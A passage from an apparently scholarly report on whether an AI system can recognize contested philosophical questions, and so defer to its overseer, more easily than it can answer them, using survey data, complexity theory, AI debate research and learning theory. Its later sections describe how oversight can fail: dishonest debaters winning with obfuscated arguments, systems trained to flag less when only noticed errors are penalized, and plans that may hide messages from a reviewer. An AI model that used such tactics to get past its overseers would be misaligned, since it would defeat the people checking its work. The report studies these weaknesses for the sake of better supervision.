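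But specialists may agree because of who chooses the specialty. The same post reports that 74 percent of 27 philosophers of religion accepted theism or leaned toward it, compared with 13 percent of philosophers generally in the same group of departments. A more natural explanation is that believers are more likely to take up the subject, not that studying religion has shown that God exists. Something similar may happen in decision theory, though nobody has shown that it does. And the post's writer, who knows the literature and favors one-boxing, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong." The question is still contested, even if the majority is right, because one specialist in five dissents and informed outsiders remain unpersuaded.

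The premise about experts therefore holds, with a qualification. The experts' failure to agree shows that it is hard to answer in a way that convinces others, but the 39 percent or the 31 percent may still be right, and for good reasons. But a system's developers can't tell which group to imitate, so they can't train the system to answer correctly by copying experts, though they can train it to report that the experts disagree.

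### Mistakes that everyone shares

The argument starts from questions that people publicly disagree about, so it helps little when everyone makes the same mistake. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that such mistakes are probably common. The inductive argument is that most other societies, past and present, have unknowingly committed serious wrongs, so ours probably has too. His example is the Romans, who kept slaves but thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice.

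The disjunctive argument is that our practices could be seriously wrong in many separate ways, so at least one practice quite likely is, even if any given one probably isn't. Suppose a society has 20 practices, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being seriously wrong. The chance that at least one is seriously wrong is about 64 percent.

The disjunctive argument weakens the premise less than it may seem to. A person can only add up possible mistakes that somebody has already raised, so a system could flag them even though most experts think each one unlikely. The inductive argument is harder to accommodate, because it suggests that there are mistakes nobody has raised yet. For example, an adviser in ancient Rome who consulted the controversies of the day would have had little reason to flag the purchase of a slave.

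Someone who believes in the asymmetry can reply that a shared mistake harms answering as well as recognizing. A Roman who never thought to question slavery would not have flagged the purchase of a slave, but he would probably also have answered wrongly if asked about it. So a system that answers on its own would do no better than one that defers.

This reply works for some shared mistakes, but others seem easy to correct once somebody raises them. If the case against a practice is plain to anyone who looks, then answering the question takes less competence than recognizing it, contrary to the argument. The best defense of the premise is that it covers only most questions, so it allows exceptions. But nobody can check whether it holds for most questions, because nobody can count the ones that people have yet to notice.

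The survey shows how a list of questions leaves things out. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a discussion document that preceded the survey, reports that the questions went through many rounds of suggestions and feedback. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that at least half of the invited philosophers would know and that worked as multiple choice. They included none from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because it was too difficult to find any that met both conditions, and they said afterward that they could have done more to reflect the diversity of philosophy. *Where the Light Is Better*, an essay about the survey in the magazine The Point, opens with the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, some way from where he dropped them, because the light is better there. The selection rules are sensible for a survey, but a system that took its catalog from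 the survey would recognize only questions already familiar to the kind of philosopher who was invited.

Public disagreement also includes many questions that have no bearing on what anyone should do. Among the philosophers who answered the survey's question about a statue and the lump of clay it consists of, 30 percent thought they are one thing and 42 percent thought they are two. A system that deferred whenever its decision touched a listed dispute might needlessly ask a statue's owner to settle this question before filling in a customs form.

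A good reply to this objection is that the next premise requires theories that recommend different acts, and philosophers on both sides of the statue dispute would write "1" on the form. So the argument doesn't require a system to know which disputes matter in general, only whether the theories in a given dispute lead to different choices in the case at hand.

### Which theories count as serious

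Naming two serious theories, if that is enough, is easy in the purchasing case. A review of *Newcomb's Problem*, an essay collection edited by Arif Ahmed, describes evidentialism and causalism as the two leading approaches to rational choice. It says that, on the standard view, evidentialism recommends taking one box and causalism recommends taking both. Anyone can look this up. Finding two theories that disagree shows that there is a question, but failing to find them does not show that there is none.

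However, somebody has to decide which theories are serious. If we don't limit ourselves to those, every decision depends on a contested question, because some theory condemns any given act. An obvious method is to count how many experts hold each theory, and the survey shows the results of doing so.

Suppose a theory counts as serious if at least 20 percent of philosophers accept it or lean toward it. Only the psychological view of personal identity then qualifies, so personal identity is no longer a contested question and the advance directive doesn't depend on one. If the threshold is 15 percent, the biological view also qualifies, and the hospital's software should flag the directive. The further-fact view still doesn't qualify, because only 14.9 percent of philosophers accept it or lean toward it.

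The same is true of the ethics question. If a school's catering program orders eggs, it takes a side against veganism, which 18.4 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward. At a threshold of 15 percent, the program has something to flag. At 20 percent, only omnivorism and vegetarianism remain, and both permit eggs, so there is nothing to flag.

The result also depends on whose opinions we count. In the departments that Bourget and Chalmers picked for comparison with 2009, 21 percent of philosophers favored veganism. Among the 64 applied ethicists who answered, 41 percent did, making it their most popular answer. So at a threshold of 30 percent, the program would flag the eggs if its developers had consulted applied ethicists, but not if they had consulted philosophers in general.

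Very low thresholds have the opposite problem. Of the 1,092 philosophers who answered the survey's question about other minds, 22 accepted or leaned toward the view that some particles are conscious. A system that took seriously any view with 2 percent support would have to consider the welfare of particles even in ordinary tasks, such as moving a box.

The best reply is that judging whether a theory is serious takes less competence than judging whether it is true. A journal editor can often tell that a paper deserves referees without being able to tell whether its argument works. She relies on signs such as whether the author knows the literature and whether good philosophers have thought the view worth criticizing, and a system that is bad at philosophy could learn to use the same signs. The threshold for deferring also needn't be exactly right. If unneeded deferrals do little harm, developers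 can set it low and accept some.

This makes the premise about serious theories depend on the premise about costs, because a low threshold is safe only while the overseer has time to review the cases it flags. In some cases, waiting is also not neutral. If an ethics committee takes two weeks to discuss whether the woman with dementia should get antibiotics, and the ward withholds them in the meantime, the hospital has in effect followed the directive. If the ward treats her in the meantime, the hospital has acted on Dresser's view for two weeks. Treating her first is probably still better, since the committee can stop the treatment later but can't undo a death. But someone who thinks the directive is binding would say the hospital had already wronged her by treating her.

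Another difficulty is that some philosophical theories don't recommend acts. The psychological view is about what makes someone the same person over time, and it doesn't settle whether to give antibiotics. To get a recommendation from it, one has to add that a directive has authority only over the person who signed it. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about the treatment of such patients, so a system can cite them and skip this step. But where no one has yet applied a theory to a particular kind of decision, the system has to find the connecting assumption itself, and can't recognize the question just by looking up a published disagreement.

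### Answering without choosing a theory

The argument also assumes that answering requires a reason to prefer one theory to another. But no such reason is needed when an act is acceptable under every rival theory, as with the accountant's third charity.

The purchasing agent is another example. If its owner sets a policy before the supplier makes a forecast based on it, causal, evidential and functional decision theory all favor declining the rebate. An owner who can do the arithmetic will choose that policy, and she may never learn that philosophers disagree about the problem.

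There are also ways to decide when no act is acceptable to everyone. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that there are distinctive norms for how a person should decide when she does not know which moral theory is true. If they are right, the premise is false as it stands, because the grant-maker can choose well between hens and people by weighing the theories, without first deciding who is right about hens.

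A defender of the asymmetry can answer both points, starting with the norms. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the correct way to decide depends on what kind of information the theories provide. Some theories only rank acts from best to worst, while others also indicate how much better one act is than another. Only sometimes can we compare the sizes of these differences across theories.

So to use these norms, the grant-maker has to find out what kind of theories she has, and whether a hen-year on one view is comparable with a human year on another. That comparison is why she got opposite results when she averaged *w* in hen-years and in human years. Philosophers can also dispute the norms themselves. Weighing the theories may well be easier than settling which is true, but it is still much harder than noticing that they conflict.

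An owner who happens to find an act that is acceptable under every theory is in a good position, but no one can rely on luck to find one. To know that an act is acceptable on every serious view, she needs to know what the serious views are, which is the same knowledge that recognizing a philosophical question requires. Comparing projects column by column also depends on this knowledge. The accountant could pick the third charity because somebody had put both columns in his spreadsheet. Without the hen column, he would have compared the projects only on their benefits to people and called the winner the best on every count.

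So in a particular case, finding an acceptable act can be easier than recognizing the question, but a system that has to find such acts reliably across many kinds of decisions usually needs to recognize the questions too. The premise should therefore be that answering requires a reason to prefer one theory, a defensible way of weighing the theories, or knowledge that some act is acceptable under all of them. With this change, the argument still holds for most decisions in which the options really conflict.

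### Testimony and insight

So far, this report has used "recognizing" for two different achievements. A person recognizes a question *by testimony* if she knows from the disagreement among experts that her decision depends on it. She recognizes it *by insight* if she sees the difficulty for herself.

A buyer who recognizes Newcomb's problem by testimony has read that philosophers disagree about cases in which someone has predicted your choice, and she sees that the supplier has predicted hers. A buyer who recognizes it by insight notices, without having read about it, that the parts are already on the dock, so claiming the rebate must leave her $1,000 better off, and that buyers who claim it usually end up with the ordinary parts. She is puzzled because each observation seems to settle the matter, but the first favors claiming the rebate and the second favors declining it.

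The argument strongly supports the claim that recognizing by testimony is easier than answering. The disagreement is on public record, as are the theories and most of what they recommend in familiar cases. The buyer who goes by testimony can even calculate when the dispute doesn't affect her choice, without finding either theory appealing. If the supplier's forecasts were right only 50.2 percent of the time, evidential decision theory would agree with causal decision theory that she should claim the rebate, so she would have nothing to flag.

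Testimony may not even take much philosophical skill. In their article on the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report that they also asked philosophers to estimate how their colleagues would answer, and that the estimates were quite inaccurate. A clerk with the survey's results would know better than a typical professor how divided the profession is. He needs the habit of looking things up and some care in reading them, and developers can train and test both in a machine.

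The argument has almost no bearing on insight. To see for herself why the purchasing decision is difficult, the buyer has to appreciate the reasoning on both sides and find neither obviously mistaken. That is a good part of what a philosopher does to reach an answer. It may still be easier than answering, since plenty of students appreciate both arguments and never choose between them. But the four premises don't show this, and the number of experts who disagree doesn't measure how hard it is to see why they disagree.

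People who are very good at philosophy can also lack insight into a question that others find central. The philosopher who discussed these matters with Dai gave the example of Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters* and badly wanted other philosophers to agree with him. Parfit believed in normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favor of an act regardless of what the agent wants. Bernard Williams, one of the leading moral philosophers of the time, "didn't have the concept," and neither man could get the other to see the question his way. Yet anyone who had read about their disagreement could have flagged a decision that depended on it.

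This helps to explain why Christiano and Dai talked past each other. An employee who is terrible at philosophy can learn that certain questions should go to his employer, much as a color-blind electrician can learn from the labels which wire is red. Dai granted roughly this much, but he was worried about people's lack of insight, which labels don't remedy.

Labels also take time to appear. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced other philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. If a supplier had made its offer to a manufacturer in 1968, a buyer who relied on testimony would have found no dispute about it to look up. The arguments for claiming and for declining the rebate would have been as strong as they are now, but she would have had to notice the conflict between them herself.

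## Comparison with checking a solution and finding one

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Suppose someone wants to know whether any of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 add up to 128. She may have to try many of the 64 possible selections to find out, but if someone suggests 23, 47 and 58, she can check the suggestion with two additions. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking a suggestion still takes at most 59 additions. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples, because they take a long time to solve and almost none to check.

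Recognizing a philosophical question looks a little like checking a solution, and answering it looks like finding one. Because of this partial likeness, computer science gives some support to the claim that recognizing is easier than answering. The support applies mainly when a system reports that a decision depends on a contested question, and much less when it reports that a decision doesn't.

### Certificates, NP and co-NP

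The friend's suggestion is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a claim even if they couldn't have found the evidence themselves. Computer scientists use certificates to sort yes-or-no problems into classes. A problem is in *P* if a computer can answer it quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means roughly that doubling the length of the question multiplies the work by no more than some fixed factor, such as four or eight. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in *co-NP* if every "no" has such a certificate.

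The problem of hitting a target sum is in NP. But if the target changes from 128 to 125, the answer becomes no, because the nearest totals are 124, from 58 and 66, and 126, from 14, 23, 31 and 58. The friend now has no short proof to offer. He could write out all 64 selections with their totals, but with 60 numbers there would be far too many to write out. Nobody has found a short certificate for "no" that works for every list, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

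Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but they haven't proved it. If the two classes were the same, then whenever a computer could check solutions quickly, it could also find them quickly. So even in mathematics, the general claim that finding is harder than checking is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one.

### Composite numbers and satisfiability

Sometimes one can show that a solution exists without finding it. For example, one can show that 91 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, without finding those numbers. By Fermat's little theorem, if *p* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *p*, then dividing *a*ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would therefore leave 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite. A person can work out this remainder in nine multiplications, by squaring repeatedly and keeping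 only remainders, without using the factors 7 and 13.

A computer can show almost at once that a 2,000-digit number is composite. But Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that if someone made the number by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes, recovering those primes is practically impossible, although checking them would take a split second. For such numbers, recognizing that factors exist is much easier than finding them, at least with known methods.

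Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but *a*^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561 for every *a* that shares no factor with 561. Mathematicians have since found fast tests without such exceptions.

Boolean satisfiability works differently. It asks whether one can set a list of true-or-false variables so that several conditions all hold. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Cara, which gives three variables and these conditions:

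- At least one of Ann and Bob must come.
- Ann will come only if Cara does.
- Cara won't come if Ann does.
- Bob will come only if Cara does.

Suppose also that the host has a machine that tells her whether a set of conditions can all hold, but never gives her a guest list. She can still get one out of it:

1. She enters the four conditions, and the machine answers yes.
2. She adds "Ann comes" and asks again. Cara would now have to come and also stay away, so the machine answers no. Ann must be absent from any list that works.
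3. She replaces that condition with "Ann doesn't come," adds "Bob comes," and gets a yes.
4. She adds "Cara comes" and gets another yes.

She needed four questions to find her guest list, Bob and Cara. With 100 guests she would need at most 101 questions, though there are more than a million trillion trillion possible lists. A fast way to tell whether a solution exists therefore gives a fast way to find one, so recognizing can't be much easier than answering.

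The method works because each time the host settles one guest, the remaining problem is another satisfiability problem, which the machine can also handle. A test for compositeness doesn't allow this because it shows whether a number has factors, but not whether it has a factor below a chosen limit. If it showed that, we could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

Philosophy has problems of both kinds. Suppose a grant-maker can fund any combination of ten projects, and a system can reliably tell her whether at least one combination is acceptable under every serious theory. She first asks whether such a combination exists. If it does, she asks whether one exists that includes the first project, and includes the project only if the answer is yes. She then does the same for each remaining project, keeping her earlier choices fixed. After eleven questions she has an acceptable combination.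 So when answering means finding an acceptable act, reliably knowing that one exists takes almost as much competence as finding it.

But she can't find a value for *w*, the worth of a hen-year outside a cage relative to a healthy human year, in the same way. If she asks whether the ranking would still depend on a contested question assuming *w* is 0.02, the system answers no, so she learns that *w* was the source of the dependence. It would also answer no if she assumed 0.002. However many values she tries, the answers give her no reason to prefer one over another, just as the remainder of 64 shows that 91 is composite without showing that 7 is a factor.

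### Flags and silence

When the purchasing agent flags the supplier's offer, it can attach something close to a certificate, namely two serious theories that recommend different acts. The owner can check that causal decision theory favors claiming the rebate and evidential decision theory favors declining it, even if she didn't know either theory beforehand and has no opinion about which is right.

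A disagreement between serious theories is only close to a certificate, because nobody has an agreed procedure for checking that a theory is serious. The disagreement also doesn't show that enough depends on it to justify deferring to the owner. An owner can confirm that two theories conflict and still think the agent should have handled the matter itself.

When the agent stays silent, it implicitly claims that no serious theory would change the decision. Two examples can't confirm this, because it is a claim about every serious theory. Even if the agent showed that all 40 theories in a catalog recommend the same act, it would have covered only those 40.

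A claim about all cases can have a certificate. A number like 97 is prime if no number from 2 to 96 divides it, and mathematicians have short certificates for primes too. A short argument can also cover many philosophical views. The comparison that put the disease-control charity ahead of both the hen project and the clinic covers every value of *w* from zero upward. But it doesn't cover the view that no charity should help poultry farmers, because that objection isn't about *w*. Nobody has an argument that covers every view that informed people hold or might come to hold.

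An overseer can confirm that a flagged decision raises a philosophical question more easily than she can confirm that an unflagged one does not, so she is more likely to find false alarms than misses. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions and flags 50, and that 19 of the 950 unflagged decisions are misses, meaning they raise a question the system failed to flag. She can review the 50 flags and find the false alarms. If she also reviews 50 of the unflagged decisions at random, the chance that her sample contains no misses is more than one in three. Even when the sample does contain a miss, it helps only if she can recognize the question without a flag.

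Training could make this worse. If developers penalize a system only for the errors its overseers notice, they will penalize false alarms much more often than misses, and the system will probably learn to flag less. To prevent this, they need decisions that they already know involve a contested question.

### Whether checking is easier in general

The idea that checking is easier than finding has become a principle in AI safety. The alignment researcher Jan Leike calls it "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and gives the example of a large program. Finding every bug is hard for anyone, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, a person can judge fairly easily whether it is one.

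In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the principle that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. He says people have only observed that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

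Readers objected that "generate" had changed meaning. Finding a solution to a given problem is hard for many problems in NP, whereas writing a program that halts is more like inventing a problem to fit a known solution. Another reader argued that for a fixed problem, a checker never has to do more work than a finder, because it can ignore the proposed proof and run the finder's method. This is correct if the checker can run that method, but an overseer who is worse at philosophy than the system can't simply repeat its reasoning.

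The argument about everyday cases is more relevant to philosophy. One commenter wrote that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth's side replied that reviewers are not expected to catch every error, and that if missing one were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a problem is enough for delegating work to AI.

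The commenter also argued that it is easy to confirm a correct report of a security hole in a program, even though finding the hole is extremely hard. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once somebody pointed them out. Another reader objected that if we keep fixing the holes an AI reports and asking for more, we still never have good reason to believe that the program does exactly what we want. Someone else compared the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to problems in co-NP, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that no message is there.

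Both sides were mostly right, since one meant confirming a reported fault and the other meant confirming that there are no faults. Raising a flag is like reporting a security hole, and staying silent is like claiming that the program is secure. Hidden commitments are in one way less of a problem than malicious code, because usually nobody is trying to conceal them. But that also means there is usually nobody who knows where they are and could reveal them later.

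One suggestion from the thread is to restrict the options so that difficult cases never need checking. Nobody can tell in general whether a program halts, but a programmer who wants one that obviously halts can leave out loops. Many websites don't let visitors write HTML, the code that web pages use, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece is harmless, so they offer a simpler format. A manufacturer could likewise let its purchasing agent buy only at posted prices that don't depend on a forecast of what the agent will do. The agent would then avoid Newcomb's problem without recognizing it, though the firm would lose some good deals. The restriction still has to be chosen carefully, because it can contain a hidden commitment, as leaving hens out of the ranking does.

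### Recognizing good philosophy

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposed a philosophical version of Leike's principle in a July 2026 guest post for Forethought, claiming that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The post builds a plan on this claim. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions, and developers would modify the systems to do better. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. If the graders at each stage can judge reasoning somewhat better than their own, philosophical competence could rise far above the human level.

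The blogger doesn't claim that this must work. At some level, the ability to judge answers might stop exceeding the ability to produce them. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might also reason equally well and never agree. One proposed check is to run several such ladders separately and trust the conclusions they converge on.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter quoted the claim about recognizing good philosophy and asked, "Why do we think this is true?" The commenter also rejected the post's picture of philosophy as mostly independent of experience. For example, we believe that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe because evidence supports a model of physics in which they do, and nobody worked this out by thinking alone. If moral knowledge grows in the same way, an AI that only reasons won't get far, however well other AIs grade it.

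The post's main reason for the claim is that the same pattern holds in other fields. This reason is weaker than it looks, because judges in those fields can often learn from results. A chess player who can't play like a grandmaster can still see who wins, but an admirer of Derek Parfit's arguments has no comparable result to check.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, offer better support for a more modest claim, that people can evaluate philosophical arguments with less controversy than philosophical conclusions, especially when they see an argument next to the position it attacks. They note that few large philosophical disputes have ever ended, but that both sides often acknowledge that a particular argument is important. They collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other fields, and rated each for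 qualities such as correctness and strength.

One position in the collection is a joke about deriving "ought" from "is." It argues that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he morally ought to, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise, about what Aunt Dahlia believes, already contains an "ought." Three raters gave this critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports her belief. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that locates the "ought" in the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. The language model Opus 4 mistakenly rated the first critique's strength at 0.9.

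The raters' agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because one person rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and far fewer had several raters. More importantly, each critique identifies where the supposed flaw is, like the friend's suggestion of 23, 47 and 58. Good ratings therefore show that people can check a philosophical objection, but not that they would have thought of it, or noticed that anything was wrong, while reading the argument alone.

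### Flaws that nobody can locate

A person can also be sure that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. This happened in experiments on debate, a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks a winner. Researchers hoped the judge wouldn't have to follow the whole argument, because the honest debater would point her to the step where the other side went wrong.

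Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that people playing the dishonest debater could often win by using *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments in which a few steps are false and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

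To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then supports the smaller claim in the same way. After many rounds, he has either a true claim to defend or enough false ones to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can show to be composite but nobody is known to have factored. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows one of these statements is false. If she could always say which, she could keep narrowing the range and factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because she could probably convince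 the judge that her proof is much easier to check than his. They found the same difficulty with ordinary physics problems, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

In the hard cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. The judge can see the same thing when an honest debater defends a complicated truth and the opponent falsely insists that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument.

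A flag is easy to confirm only if it names the rival theories and the acts they recommend, which limits the advantage of flags over silence. Suppose a system reviews a long plan for reforming a hospital and reports that some step probably takes a contested view for granted, but it can't say which step or which view. The report may be correct, and the system may have done the first recognizing task, sensing, very well. But the overseer can't distinguish this report from one by a system that tends to flag long plans whatever they contain.

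An overseer could reward a second AI for finding serious theories that would change a decision, and treat its failure to find any as evidence that there are none. Barnes and Christiano say that the judge can trust such a failure only if there is reason to expect that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That expectation is reasonable now for a question about Newcomb's problem, but nobody knows how likely a search is to succeed for a question that no philosopher has raised.

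### What recent work on debate adds

Obfuscated arguments are still a central worry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names them as the main way debate might fail to reach the same result as a full examination. Researchers have responded by changing the rules so that a debater who can't find the flaw can still win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a false step so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable. So the estimator wins, on average, without locating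 the mistake. Some correct arguments also lose, because the method works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from the paper's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. In its example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most published papers support it, and she says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks at random from the papers she named, and each pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. After 20 picks, the chance that he has missed every lie is at most about 0.3 percent. But if Alice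 says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false report would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

This objection is close to the recognizing task of showing the assumption. Suppose the grant-maker's argument for the clinic has 30 correct steps about costs and medical outcomes and one step that sets *w* at 0.004, and changing that value to 0.006 reverses the conclusion. An opponent can point this out without showing that 0.004 is wrong. Debate could therefore encourage systems to reveal what their plans take for granted when a decision depends on one disputed number, even if nobody can say what the number should be.

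It helps less with silence. The claim that none of 40 listed theories would change a decision consists of 40 smaller claims, any one of which could be false. If exactly one is false, a random check finds it one time in 40, so Bob saves almost no work compared with checking the whole list. He could check all 40, but he can't similarly break down the further claim that the list includes every theory worth considering. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research on supervising capable AI generally assumes that the problem belongs to a class in which people can certify whether the AI's solution is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, focus on problems that have checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no." When the problem is whether a decision rests on a contested question, only "yes" seems to have something like a proof.

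Experiments also show that an objection helps only if the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker language models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without testing them. A single objection gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This fits the idea that a flag is valuable mainly for the checkable evidence it provides.

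People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help. Results varied among model judges. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. All of the questions had known answers, so the researchers could score the judges. Every judge also received the question and two rival answers, but an overseer receives neither when the system stays silent.

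## What learning theory says about knowing when not to answer

A system that fails to flag a question has in effect answered it, because it goes ahead and acts. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from examples, includes several results about systems that may say "I don't know" instead of answering. In some settings, knowing when to decline takes little more than bookkeeping, but in others it is as hard as answering or much harder.

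### A price for declining

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a machine should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, where *c* is between 0 and 1. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, then giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore answer only when *p* is at least 1 − *c*.

Suppose the purchasing agent has to decide whether an invoice is a duplicate. A mistake costs the firm $1,000, and asking the owner costs $50 of her time, so *c* is 0.05 and the agent should answer only if it is at least 95 percent sure. At 97 percent, answering costs $30 on average, which is less than asking. At 90 percent, answering costs $100, so the agent should ask.

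*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. But it has to get the side right. If the agent reports 97 percent and is correct only 80 percent of the time when it does so, each of those answers costs $200 on average, four times as much as asking. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls the exact knowledge that Chow's rule relies on "impossible in practice," and according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier researchers found that the rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off.

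For philosophical questions, the rule gives reasons both against and for the asymmetry. It bases the decision to decline on probabilities over the answers, and giving defensible probabilities to rival answers is already one way of answering. But these probabilities can be much rougher than those needed to choose an act. A decision theorist who is 90 percent sure that two-boxing is right should still defer when *c* is 0.05.

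The hen example shows this better, because the grant-maker's two mistakes are not equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule that covers such cases: decline when the average loss from answering reaches *c*. Suppose again that *w* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.002. In healthy human years, the hens are the better option, but funding them loses 60 if *w* is 0.002, or 30 on average, about 14 percent of the project's average value of 220. In hen-years, the clinic is better, but funding it loses 15,000 if *w* is 0.02, or 7,500 on average, about 27 percent of its average value of 27,500. In either unit, she should ask someone if asking takes only an afternoon, so the choice of unit, which made the answers so hard to weigh, doesn't affect whether she should defer.

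### A learner that must never be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may decline to answer, but whose answers must all be correct to within a small margin of error, except for a small chance of failure. Both the margin and the chance are fixed in advance. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary chooses the inputs, which arrive one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know," and after declining it observes the correct answer. It aims to decline as few times as possible.

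One method works for any finite list of hypotheses that includes the correct one. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen and answers a new input only when they all agree. Otherwise it declines, observes the correct answer and crosses out every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each time it declines, it crosses out at least one, so a learner with 90 hypotheses declines at most 89 times.

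Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. Suppose four regulars come in one night and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of those four and the peacemaker one of the six who stayed home, which leaves 24 pairs. The owner still can't name the instigator, but he can be certain there will be no fight on a night when only the other six come.

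A system with a catalog of serious theories could work the same way, acting when the theories all imply the same act and asking when they don't.

Sometimes one can even tell, without listing any hypotheses, that the evidence leaves a question open. If an apple, a pear and a plum together cost $3 and an apple costs $1, a pear and a plum together must cost $2. Someone who has no idea what plums cost can show with simple algebra that these prices don't determine the price of a plum. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that chooses routes through a network. An agent that fills the gaps in its knowledge with a plausible guess keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers one that costs 12. An agent that tracks what it can't infer tries the unknown route and finds that it costs less.

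So far, this favors the asymmetry. But a learner that must never be wrong can end up declining to answer almost every time. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows this with a simple problem. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs is positive. A learner that guesses "negative" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the positive input. A learner that may never err can't call any new input negative until it has found the positive one. If the positive input comes last, this learner declines 999 times.

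More generally, if a learner that is never wrong guesses whenever it would have declined, it always answers and makes no more mistakes than it would have had declines. In this setting, learning when to decline is therefore never easier than learning to answer with few mistakes, and Li and colleagues note that for some problems it is exponentially harder. That counts against the asymmetry if we measure difficulty by how many lessons a learner needs.

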